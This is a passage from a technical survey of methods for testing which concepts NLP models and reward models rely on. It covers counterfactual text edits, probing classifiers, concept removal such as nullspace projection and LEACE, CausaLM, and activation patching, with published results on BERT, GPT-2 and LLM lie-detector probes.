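Ravuru and Srivastava then used the verified patterns to retrain the models. The method that worked best for BERT on natural language inference trains a simple model on the patterns alone, then trains BERT mainly on what the simple model can't predict. It also reweights the examples so that each pattern is less predictive of the label.

BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. It still scored only 55%, 19% and 35% on the three kinds of non-entailment. RoBERTa's overall HANS score rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. Much of the improvement didn't depend on the elaborate search. With a simpler version of the training method, BERT scored 63.8% using the patterns from the search and 60.5% using single words chosen by a standard statistic (in one training run).

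The researchers also trained classifiers to detect toxic online comments. Six of the ten patterns they found contained words for religious, racial or other identities. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of identity and label from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. On BERT, one of the ten patterns failed a stricter test in which GPT-4o removed only that pattern. Leaving it out improved the result by 1.2 points. This was less than the variation between training runs, so there is little evidence that verifying the patterns made the retraining more effective.

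BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and the versions in these experiments have roughly a hundred million parameters each, so the number of patterns they use is weak evidence about current models.

### Edited job applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested how seven larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and suggested concepts that might affect the decision. It then wrote two versions of many other applications, one that made a concept more prominent and one that removed or reversed it.

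Only pairs with different decisions count in the statistical test. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, a model accepts 60 only in the female version and 40 only in the male version. The effect is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. If the model changed its decisions at random, the two numbers would be about equal, so the test checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or other details that suggested they were Black. The differences were about 3 to 5 points. The researchers were looking for influences that the models don't mention, so they left out any concept that a model often cited in its reasoning. Across all the tasks, about a third of the effects they reported had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

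Some edits signalled gender with pronouns, some with first names ("Neil" became "Neila") and others with explicit descriptions such as "male Director". Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points across the four versions that produced a reportable effect. The measured effect of gender therefore depends on how someone edited the text.

### CEBaB

Edited pairs can be used to check the many methods that estimate, without editing any text, how much a concept affects a model's output. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 2,299 real restaurant reviews to make one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating falls from four stars to two.

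The finished dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended label.

The star ratings show how much each aspect matters to readers, and the same pairs show how much it affects a model's output. The table gives the average change when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

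| Aspect | Change in readers' rating (stars) | Change in BERT's predicted rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's figures and the readers' figures well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But BERT reacted about 45% more strongly to service than readers did, and 37% more strongly to ambiance.

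Each explanation method predicted how BERT's output would change for each edit, and its score was the distance between the prediction and the actual change. The simple baseline was a form of matching. To predict BERT's output for a review if the food had been bad, it found another real review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects, and used BERT's output for that review.

This baseline was the best method overall at predicting both the direction and the size of the changes. Two other methods matched it on at least one measure: a regression on the aspect labels, and the null-space projection that Joshi and colleagues used to delete word overlap. CausaLM, which retrains a model to remove a concept from its representations, did not match it on any. The comparison was uneven because the baseline used both the direction of the edit and predicted labels for all four aspects, while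 CausaLM and several other methods had neither. Part of the baseline's advantage probably comes from holding the other aspects fixed, which is the right correction when they are the main confounders.

### Counterfactuals from an explicit causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERTy* that CEBaB's reviews are short and cover only four concepts, with simple relations between them. They also argue that a crowdworker's edit only approximates the true counterfactual, because nobody knows exactly how the original review came about.

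In their benchmark, the researchers specify a causal model in which each concept's value depends on the concepts that influence it and on random noise. A language model then turns the values into a text, using a randomly chosen template and persona. To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate everything it influences, and generate the text again with the same noise, template and persona. For example, if age influences experience in the causal model of a CV, changing the applicant's age can also change the jobs listed. CEBaB's editors, by contrast, had to keep every other aspect the same.

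The benchmark covers disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. Matching again did best, this time using the internal representations of a model fine-tuned on the same data to choose matches, but it still left a lot of room for improvement. Toker and colleagues also found that some large models, such as GPT-4o, reacted very little to demographic concepts, and suggest that their developers trained them not to. This is compatible with the small effects, of a few points, that Arcuschin and colleagues found. The counterfactuals are exact only for the artificial process that generated the texts, which may differ from how people write.

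### What else an edit changes

GPT-4o, the rewriter in the vowel experiment, corrected typos without being asked, and human editors also leave patterns that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones, and it did so with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The crowdworkers who revised the reviews had favourite techniques, such as putting "supposed to be" before a compliment or adding sarcastic quotation marks. A linear classifier trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews but 58.3% on original ones, apparently because it had learned correlations that the editors introduced.

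An input may also have more than one correct edit. When two crowdworkers in Kaushik and colleagues' study revised the same review to reverse its sentiment, the positions they changed overlapped by about a quarter on average, and by less in long reviews. Both versions may be reasonable, but a model can respond differently to each.

Some edits would make a text describe something implausible in the real world, as Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) note in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*. For example, a medical note about a difficult pregnancy has no natural version in which the patient is a man. Milder cases are common in automatic edits. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applications, an edit gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant with the Hispanic-sounding name Miguel Garcia. If a model's decision changes, the cause could be the religion or the unusual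 combination of name and religion. Lemberger and Saillenfest propose changing the model's internal representation of the text instead, which avoids the need to write an implausible version.

Another approach keeps the suspicious phrase and changes everything around it. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier trained on data in which every book review was positive and every film review was negative. The method would put "this book" in front of neutral phrases such as "is on the table". If the classifier still nearly always answers "positive", the phrase itself is affecting the output. In a test, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data, and the method found all of them.

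The test is lenient because Zhang, Setty and colleagues count a context as neutral if the model is almost undecided about it. A phrase that changes the model's prediction in such a context may have no effect in a review full of clear praise or criticism. The method also doesn't show whether a phrase should affect the output, so "the best movie" would pass as easily as "this book".

### Rewriting twice

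Reber and colleagues reduce the error from unintended changes by having GPT-4o rewrite each text twice, first to change the property under test and then to change it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because both should contain the unintended changes that GPT-4o tends to make. The table shows how this works for a review that began with a vowel and was full of typos.

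| Version | Begins with a vowel? | Typos? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. But the two rewrites have the same reward, which suggests that beginning with a vowel has no effect.

The method, called RATE, depends on two assumptions. Let W be the property under test, Z everything that the rewriter never changes, and ξ everything that it may change by accident, such as spelling. The first assumption is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

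R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ)

The second is that accidental changes follow the same probability distribution whichever way the rewriter changes W. If the first rewrite has accidental features ξ′ and the second has ξ″, the difference between their rewards is

[R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z)] + [R₂(ξ″) − R₂(ξ′)]

The first bracket is the effect of W. The second averages to zero over many texts, because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution. With only one rewrite, the second bracket would compare the original's spelling with GPT-4o's, and the average would include the effect of correcting typos.

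Either assumption can fail. If GPT-4o wrote more formally when making a review negative than when making it positive, the effect of formality would remain in the estimate. If typos lowered the reward more in positive reviews than in negative ones, the reward would not be a simple sum. Reber and colleagues say their proof shows that the method can work under some conditions, and add that no one can check the quality of a rewrite against a correct answer.

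RATE did well in experiments where the right answer was roughly known. In the vowel experiment, single-rewrite estimates became more negative as typos increased, while RATE's stayed near zero. In the experiment on length and sentiment, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards, but RATE's did not.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading reward models. Simple comparisons of averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long answers, which often worries developers, may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce its preference for length. According to RATE, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

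Rewriting is cheap enough to use on a large scale: rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Making a helpful answer unhelpful may change the reward by a different amount than making an unhelpful one helpful, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately as well as the average.

### Edited pairs as training data

Kaushik and colleagues also used their revised reviews for training. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted praise and "horror" predicted criticism. Because such words don't express an opinion, the editors rarely changed them. If a word appears in both versions of every review that contains it, it occurs equally often with each label in the combined data, so it no longer predicts either.

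The table compares BERT trained on about 3,400 original reviews with BERT trained on the same number of reviews, half original and half revised.

| Test data | Original reviews only | Original and revised |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

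The classifier may have improved on revised film reviews partly by learning the editors' habits. Its improvements on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence, because no one edited those texts. Most of the other classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues tested also improved on them.

Crowdworkers also revised natural language inference pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis. BERT trained on 8,300 original SNLI pairs scored 77.8% on original pairs and 44.6% on pairs with a revised premise. When trained on an equally large mixture of original and revised pairs, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. A classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on original pairs when trained on original data, and 44.0% when trained on the mixture. Many hypotheses in the mixture appeared with several premises and different labels, so their annotation artifacts were less useful for predicting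 the label.

Later findings are mixed. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers an explanation based on what editors leave unchanged. In its mathematical model, a text has robust features, which should determine the label, and spurious ones. An ideal edit changes the robust features and leaves the spurious ones alone. But a text usually has several robust features, and an editor who wants a small change may alter only one or two.

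Training on edited pairs can also teach a model to ignore real evidence. Suppose editors reverse the adjectives in a review but leave in a remark that the reviewer has seen the film three times. The remark now occurs equally often with both labels, just as "horror" does, so the model learns to ignore it even though it is evidence of enjoyment. The model may then do worse on new texts that express opinions in ways the editors seldom changed. Partly because of such findings, Ravuru and Srivastava used their edited pairs only for testing, not for retraining.

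*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to reverse the sentiment of reviews with broader, more varied edits. Adding the edited reviews to the training data improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings helped more than adding human edits. But these edits would be a poor test of what a model uses, because they change many properties at once.

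## Probing internal representations and removing information from them

Testing a model with edited texts works only if someone can write the edits. It is hard to rewrite a news article so that it discusses a different politician but is otherwise unchanged. Researchers therefore also look for concepts in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes from a text at each layer, and try to change those concepts there.

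A probe tests whether a concept can be read from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, such as past or present tense, and saves the activations. A small classifier then learns to predict the labels from them, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it to a threshold.

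High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information that predicts the concept, but not that the rest of the model uses that information.

### Readable but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task where tense could not help, using only the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. They trained other models on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for tense with new sentences. They did the same for grammatical number, using pairs with only singular subjects or only singular objects. The table shows the probe's accuracy on one of their networks, where guessing would give 50%.

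| Concept | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the concept held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent single words), which had been trained earlier on other text. When the network started with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense had varied in training.

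Networks can even retain random noise. In an artificial task, the label depended only on the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect whether a string contained the "c" with accuracy far above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy can't identify what a model relies on, and that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If the activations at a layer contain no information about a concept, later layers can't use it. But a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can detect.

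### What a probe responds to

A probe is also a classifier trained on data with correlated features, so it may learn a different feature from the intended one, as the contests between features showed. This matters for lie detectors, which are meant to tell from a model's activations whether its output is false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. They suspected that the probes' training data linked truth to other properties, so they built three test sets that reversed these links.

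| Possible confounder | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds a false answer more likely |
| A character's belief | The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood but may or may not say so |
| Compliance | The model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" |

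Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. The researchers also collected 8,916 responses, some from models in their default role and some from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. All the false answers came from models playing characters, so a probe could have separated true answers from false ones just by detecting the instruction to play a character. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same instruction, many of the probes failed.

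A new probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three tests. It may still respond to a fourth, untested confounder. The results also depend on how von Klinski and colleagues define a lie, which is a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role. A probe that tracks the beliefs of the character the model is playing fails by that definition, but it may still be detecting something real.

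*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary probes with probes deliberately trained to detect features that accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it. It reports that ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use features that are merely correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Common training methods favour the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples, and a correlated feature can widen it.

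Suppose a sentiment model represents each film review with two numbers. The first, m, is 1 if the review contains praise and −1 if it doesn't. The second, p, is 2 if the film is an obvious comedy, 1 if it is a borderline comedy, −1 if it is a borderline drama and −2 if it is an obvious drama. For obvious comedies and obvious dramas, some reviews contain praise and others don't, but every review of a borderline comedy contains praise and no review of a borderline drama does.

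A probe for comedy that uses p alone classifies every review correctly, and the nearest reviews are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that uses p + 0.5m also classifies every review correctly, but its nearest reviews are at a distance of 1.5/√1.25, or about 1.34. Training for the widest margin therefore selects the second probe over the first, even though praise adds nothing to its accuracy.

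### Iterative nullspace projection

Researchers can try to remove a concept from the activations and see whether the model's output changes. The best-known method is iterative nullspace projection, which Joshi and colleagues used to delete word overlap. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

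1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations h. Call its weights w.
2. Subtract from each h the part that lies along w:

   h ← h − (w·h / w·w) w

The probe's weighted sum w·h is now zero for every text, so the probe can no longer tell the texts apart. The vectors for which this sum is zero form the nullspace of w. The method then trains a new probe on the altered activations and removes its direction too. It repeats this until a new linear probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.

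One round of removal is rarely enough, because several directions may each encode part of the concept. If the concept has more than two values, each round can remove several directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on the embeddings of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier could at first separate the two groups perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. The accuracy of a small nonlinear network was still 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover a concept that linear probes can't detect.

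### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to find out which grammatical concepts BERT uses to predict words. They removed each concept from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The table shows results for a version of the task in which the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before anything was removed.

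| Concept removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
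| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase more easily than a word's syntactic role, but removing phrase boundaries did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with how much removing a concept hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the phrase boundaries may have been useful in earlier layers.

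The damage varied by kind of word. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing information about broad parts of speech cut its accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%, but on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

The result for syntactic role is hard to interpret because BERT's activations at this layer have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. Removing random directions did almost as much damage.

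In a second control, the researchers supplied the correct grammatical labels as extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every concept except syntactic role, where it reached 74%. This suggests the missing labels account for most of the loss, but the researchers acknowledge that a retrained layer may also make up for unrelated damage.

### Removing more than the concept

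Neither comparing targeted removal with random removal nor supplying the labels rules out confounding. If the procedure also deleted a correlated feature that BERT needs, targeted removal would still do more damage than random removal, because removing random directions would seldom delete that feature. Supplying the labels would also restore some of the lost performance, because the labels are correlated with the missing feature.

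The film reviews show how this happens. The sentiment model uses only m, so removing the genre should not affect it. But the probe for comedy uses p + 0.5m, and subtracting that direction turns the number that stood for praise into

0.8m − 0.4p

After the removal, the model gives a review with praise a score of 0 if the film is an obvious comedy and 1.6 if it is an obvious drama, although its score did not depend on genre before. A new probe could still partly predict the genre, so a second round of the procedure would remove the only remaining direction. The model's accuracy would then fall to chance, and a researcher using an amnesic test would wrongly conclude that the model had been using genre.

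Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to decide whether an MNLI pair was a contradiction, and tried to remove the presence of a negation word as a concept. To keep the classifier from learning to use negation, they trained it on examples that either all contained a negation word or all lacked one. Then they applied nullspace projection, using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees. The classifier's accuracy ended at chance at every level of correlation except zero. In two similar tests on tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

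Stopping the removal when accuracy first drops does not solve the problem. In a task with artificial data, the label and an irrelevant feature (sentence length) agreed in 80% of cases. By the time accuracy dropped, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal began.

### More precise removal

Some of the damage comes from removing too many directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes only the direction given by the difference between two groups' average activations. A single projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as repeated rounds of nullspace projection did, and it changed the rest of the embeddings less. A later method, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about a concept.

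Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Method | Syntactic role | Part of speech, detailed | Part of speech, broad |
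|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With nullspace projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used those concepts. The newer methods did give such evidence, but their effects were much smaller. Removing syntactic role lowered performance by 15 or 7 percentage points with the newer methods, compared with 85 with nullspace projection.

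These methods are more precise, but they don't solve the confounding problem. If comedies get more praise than dramas, the difference between their average activations includes some information about praise, and mean projection removes that too. More generally, no method can make a concept unreadable and leave its correlates intact. If 80% of reviews either praise a comedy or criticize a drama, a probe that can read praise from the activations can guess the genre with 80% accuracy, even after all other information about genre has been removed.

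Some methods reduce this loss by leaving the concept partly readable. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead proposes a way to keep as much task information as possible while still hiding the concept from every linear classifier. That may be a good compromise for a hiring system that must not use gender, but it is less suitable for finding out what a model uses, where the aim is to remove only the concept.

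### CausaLM and control concepts

Feder and colleagues developed CausaLM for problems like that of the politicians and adjectives. The researcher names the likely confounders, and the method tries to preserve information about them. In the causal graph for that example, arrows run from both the politician and the adjectives to the text, from the text to BERT's representation of it, and from the representation to the classifier's output. A dashed line between the politician and the adjectives means that one may influence the other, or that both may have a common cause.

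An ideal edit to the text would change the adjectives and keep the politician. CausaLM instead changes the model's representation of the text, which should lose information about the adjectives (the treated concept) and keep it about the politician (the control concept).

To achieve this, the researchers continue BERT's original training with two small classifiers attached. One predicts the politician's political orientation, and the other predicts whether a hidden word is an adjective. The combined loss is

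L = L_BERT + L_control − λ·L_treated

Both classifiers are trained to be as accurate as possible, but the minus sign means that BERT's weights change to make adjectives harder to detect. λ controls how strongly the weights are pushed in that direction. The researchers then train one sentiment classifier on ordinary BERT and another on the altered version. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two sentiment classifiers' probabilities, and they average these sums over all texts to estimate the effect.

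The example of the politicians was an illustration, and the experiments by Feder and colleagues used other concepts. They estimated the effect of adjectives on the sentiment of reviews, with other parts of speech as the control concept. They also estimated the effects of gender and race on a classifier that recognises moods, using each as the control for the other. The mood texts came from templates, so the researchers could calculate the true effect by changing, for example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" to "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". For the reviews, they calculated it by deleting every adjective. The table compares the estimates when the concept and the label were almost unrelated with those when the researchers had made the two correlate.

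| Concept | Correlation with the label | Effect from edited texts | CausaLM | Comparison of averages | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives | 0.760 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
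| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM was within 0.04 of the true effect every time. Nullspace projection greatly overestimated the effects, possibly because it doesn't protect any control concept.

The comparison of averages can understate effects here for a reason unrelated to confounding. It averages the probabilities before taking the absolute difference, so opposite effects cancel out. Deleting adjectives probably makes good reviews look less positive and bad ones less negative, which could produce a difference near zero even if the classifier depends heavily on adjectives.

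CausaLM's estimates may be slightly too high when the true effect is small. Two separately trained classifiers rarely make identical predictions, and absolute differences can't cancel out, so the estimate would be above zero even for a concept with no effect. The second classifier can also learn to use other features in place of the missing concept. The estimate therefore describes how the two models differ, not exactly what the first one relies on.

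These experiments were also not a hard test of the control concepts, because the researchers varied how strongly gender and race correlated with the mood but not how strongly they correlated with each other. On CEBaB's restaurant reviews, CausaLM did worse than simple matching.

Kumar and colleagues also give reasons to doubt adversarial training, which trains a model against a classifier that tries to detect the concept. On MNLI, it reduced a classifier's reliance on negation but did not eliminate it. On the tweets, it made little difference, and in one test it caused a classifier that had not used the concept to start using it. Kumar and colleagues trained the model on its main task at the same time, whereas CausaLM alters BERT before main-task training begins. This avoids a direct conflict between the two goals, so these results may not fully apply to CausaLM.

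In a test on the topics of film reviews, adding a second control topic lowered CausaLM's estimate from 0.207 to 0.190. This small change suggests that leaving out that topic had not biased the estimate much, but other omitted confounders still could.

### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures the completeness and selectivity of interventions on activations. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the intended concept, and selective if it leaves other concepts alone.

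They tested this on subject-verb agreement. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The intervention changes BERT's representation of the subject's number but should not change its representation of the number of the noun just before the verb.

To check the result, the researchers trained separate validation probes for both concepts. They balanced the training data for these probes so that the two numbers were unrelated, which keeps a probe for one from relying on the other. Let δ be the distance between two probability distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. When an intervention sets the subject to singular or plural,

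completeness = 1 − δ(probe's output after the intervention, intended value)

If the intervention sets the subject to plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For methods that remove the concept, the intended output is 50% for each value, and the formula becomes 1 − 2δ. The measure for the other concept is

selectivity = 1 − δ(probe's output before, probe's output after)/m

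where m is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
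| AutoAttack | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a new value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Nullspace projection | Removes the concept, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the concept, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as nullspace projection, but it pushes the activations across each classifier's boundary instead of projecting them onto it. The nonlinear methods adjust the activations until a nonlinear probe outputs the desired label. With every method, a stronger intervention changes the target concept more completely but eventually disturbs the other concept too.

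The ranking also depends on the layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer.

The low completeness of the removal methods may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measure it. Suppose an intervention removes all information about the subject's number, and the validation probe then gives answers with 90% confidence but is right only half the time. Its confidence is 0.4 away from an even split, so completeness is only 0.2 even though the information is gone. Selectivity is limited in a different way, because it covers only the concepts that someone has chosen to probe, and in this experiment it covered only one.

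Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the idea of removal. Changing "boy" to "boys" produces an ordinary sentence, but English has no form of the noun that is neither singular nor plural. Activations with number removed therefore match no real text, and neither the validation probes nor BERT's later layers have learned to handle them. Activation patching reduces this problem by copying in activations that the model computed from another real text.

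## Intervening on model components, and what such tests establish

Researchers can test a single component of a model by copying that component's activations from one run into another. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to find which components carry the effect of a person's gender on the model's prediction of the next word.

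Some tests of model components borrow the idea of a mediator, a variable through which part of an effect passes. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. If the aspirin also affects the disease, it is a mediator. In a language model, an edit to the text corresponds to the drug, the model's prediction to the patient's health, and an internal component such as a neuron to the aspirin.

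### Total, direct and indirect effects

After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. Let y(a, b) be the ratio when the model reads text a but the component under test is set to the activation it had on text b.

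| Effect | Text | Component's activation from | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | man | man | y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1 |
| Direct | man | nurse | y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1 |
| Indirect | nurse | man | y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1 |

The total effect for this prompt is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. If copying one neuron's activation from the "man" run into the "nurse" run raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21 (an invented figure), the indirect effect through that neuron would be 0.5. In a nonlinear network, the direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total, but in GPT-2 they roughly did.

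Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes an occupation and specifies a gender, so a component could be responding to either change. The total effect also reflects more than stereotyping. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the first prompt, but its total effect would still be 12.1, because "man" makes "he" more likely than "she".

Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them. The other 134 may still contribute, because many heads reduced the effect and some contributions may cancel out.

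The location of an effect can be uninformative too. The neurons with the strongest effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer, at the position of the occupation. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word in the text, so a large effect there is to be expected.

### Activation patching

Mediation analysis is one form of activation patching. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a common version with three runs. The model shows the behaviour of interest on a "clean" text but not on a "corrupted" one. In the third run, it reads the corrupted text, but the researcher copies one component's activations from the clean run. If g measures the behaviour, the result is

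recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

Suppose the clean text is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the corrupted text is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Suppose also that the log-odds of "is" over "are" are 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run (invented numbers). The corruption lowers the log-odds by 8 and the patch restores 6 of that, so the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Asiaee limits the score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that lowers the log-odds below −4 counts as 0.

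A reported recovery is an average over texts and interventions that somebody chose, and it comes with sampling error. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, estimating such an average to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 tests. That guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number in advance. Since people often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, Asiaee proposes intervals that remain valid however often one checks. When he applied them to published circuits in GPT-2, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. (A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces some behaviour.)

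One can also patch only part of an activation. The example with the senators comes from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, who tested 29 grammatical tasks this way. For a direction a of length 1, they replaced the activation f(b) of one text with

f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

where f(s) is the activation of the paired text. Only the part along a changes. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, swapping along a linear probe's direction moved the log-odds towards the other text's answer by 3.42 on average, compared with 0.01 for a random direction.

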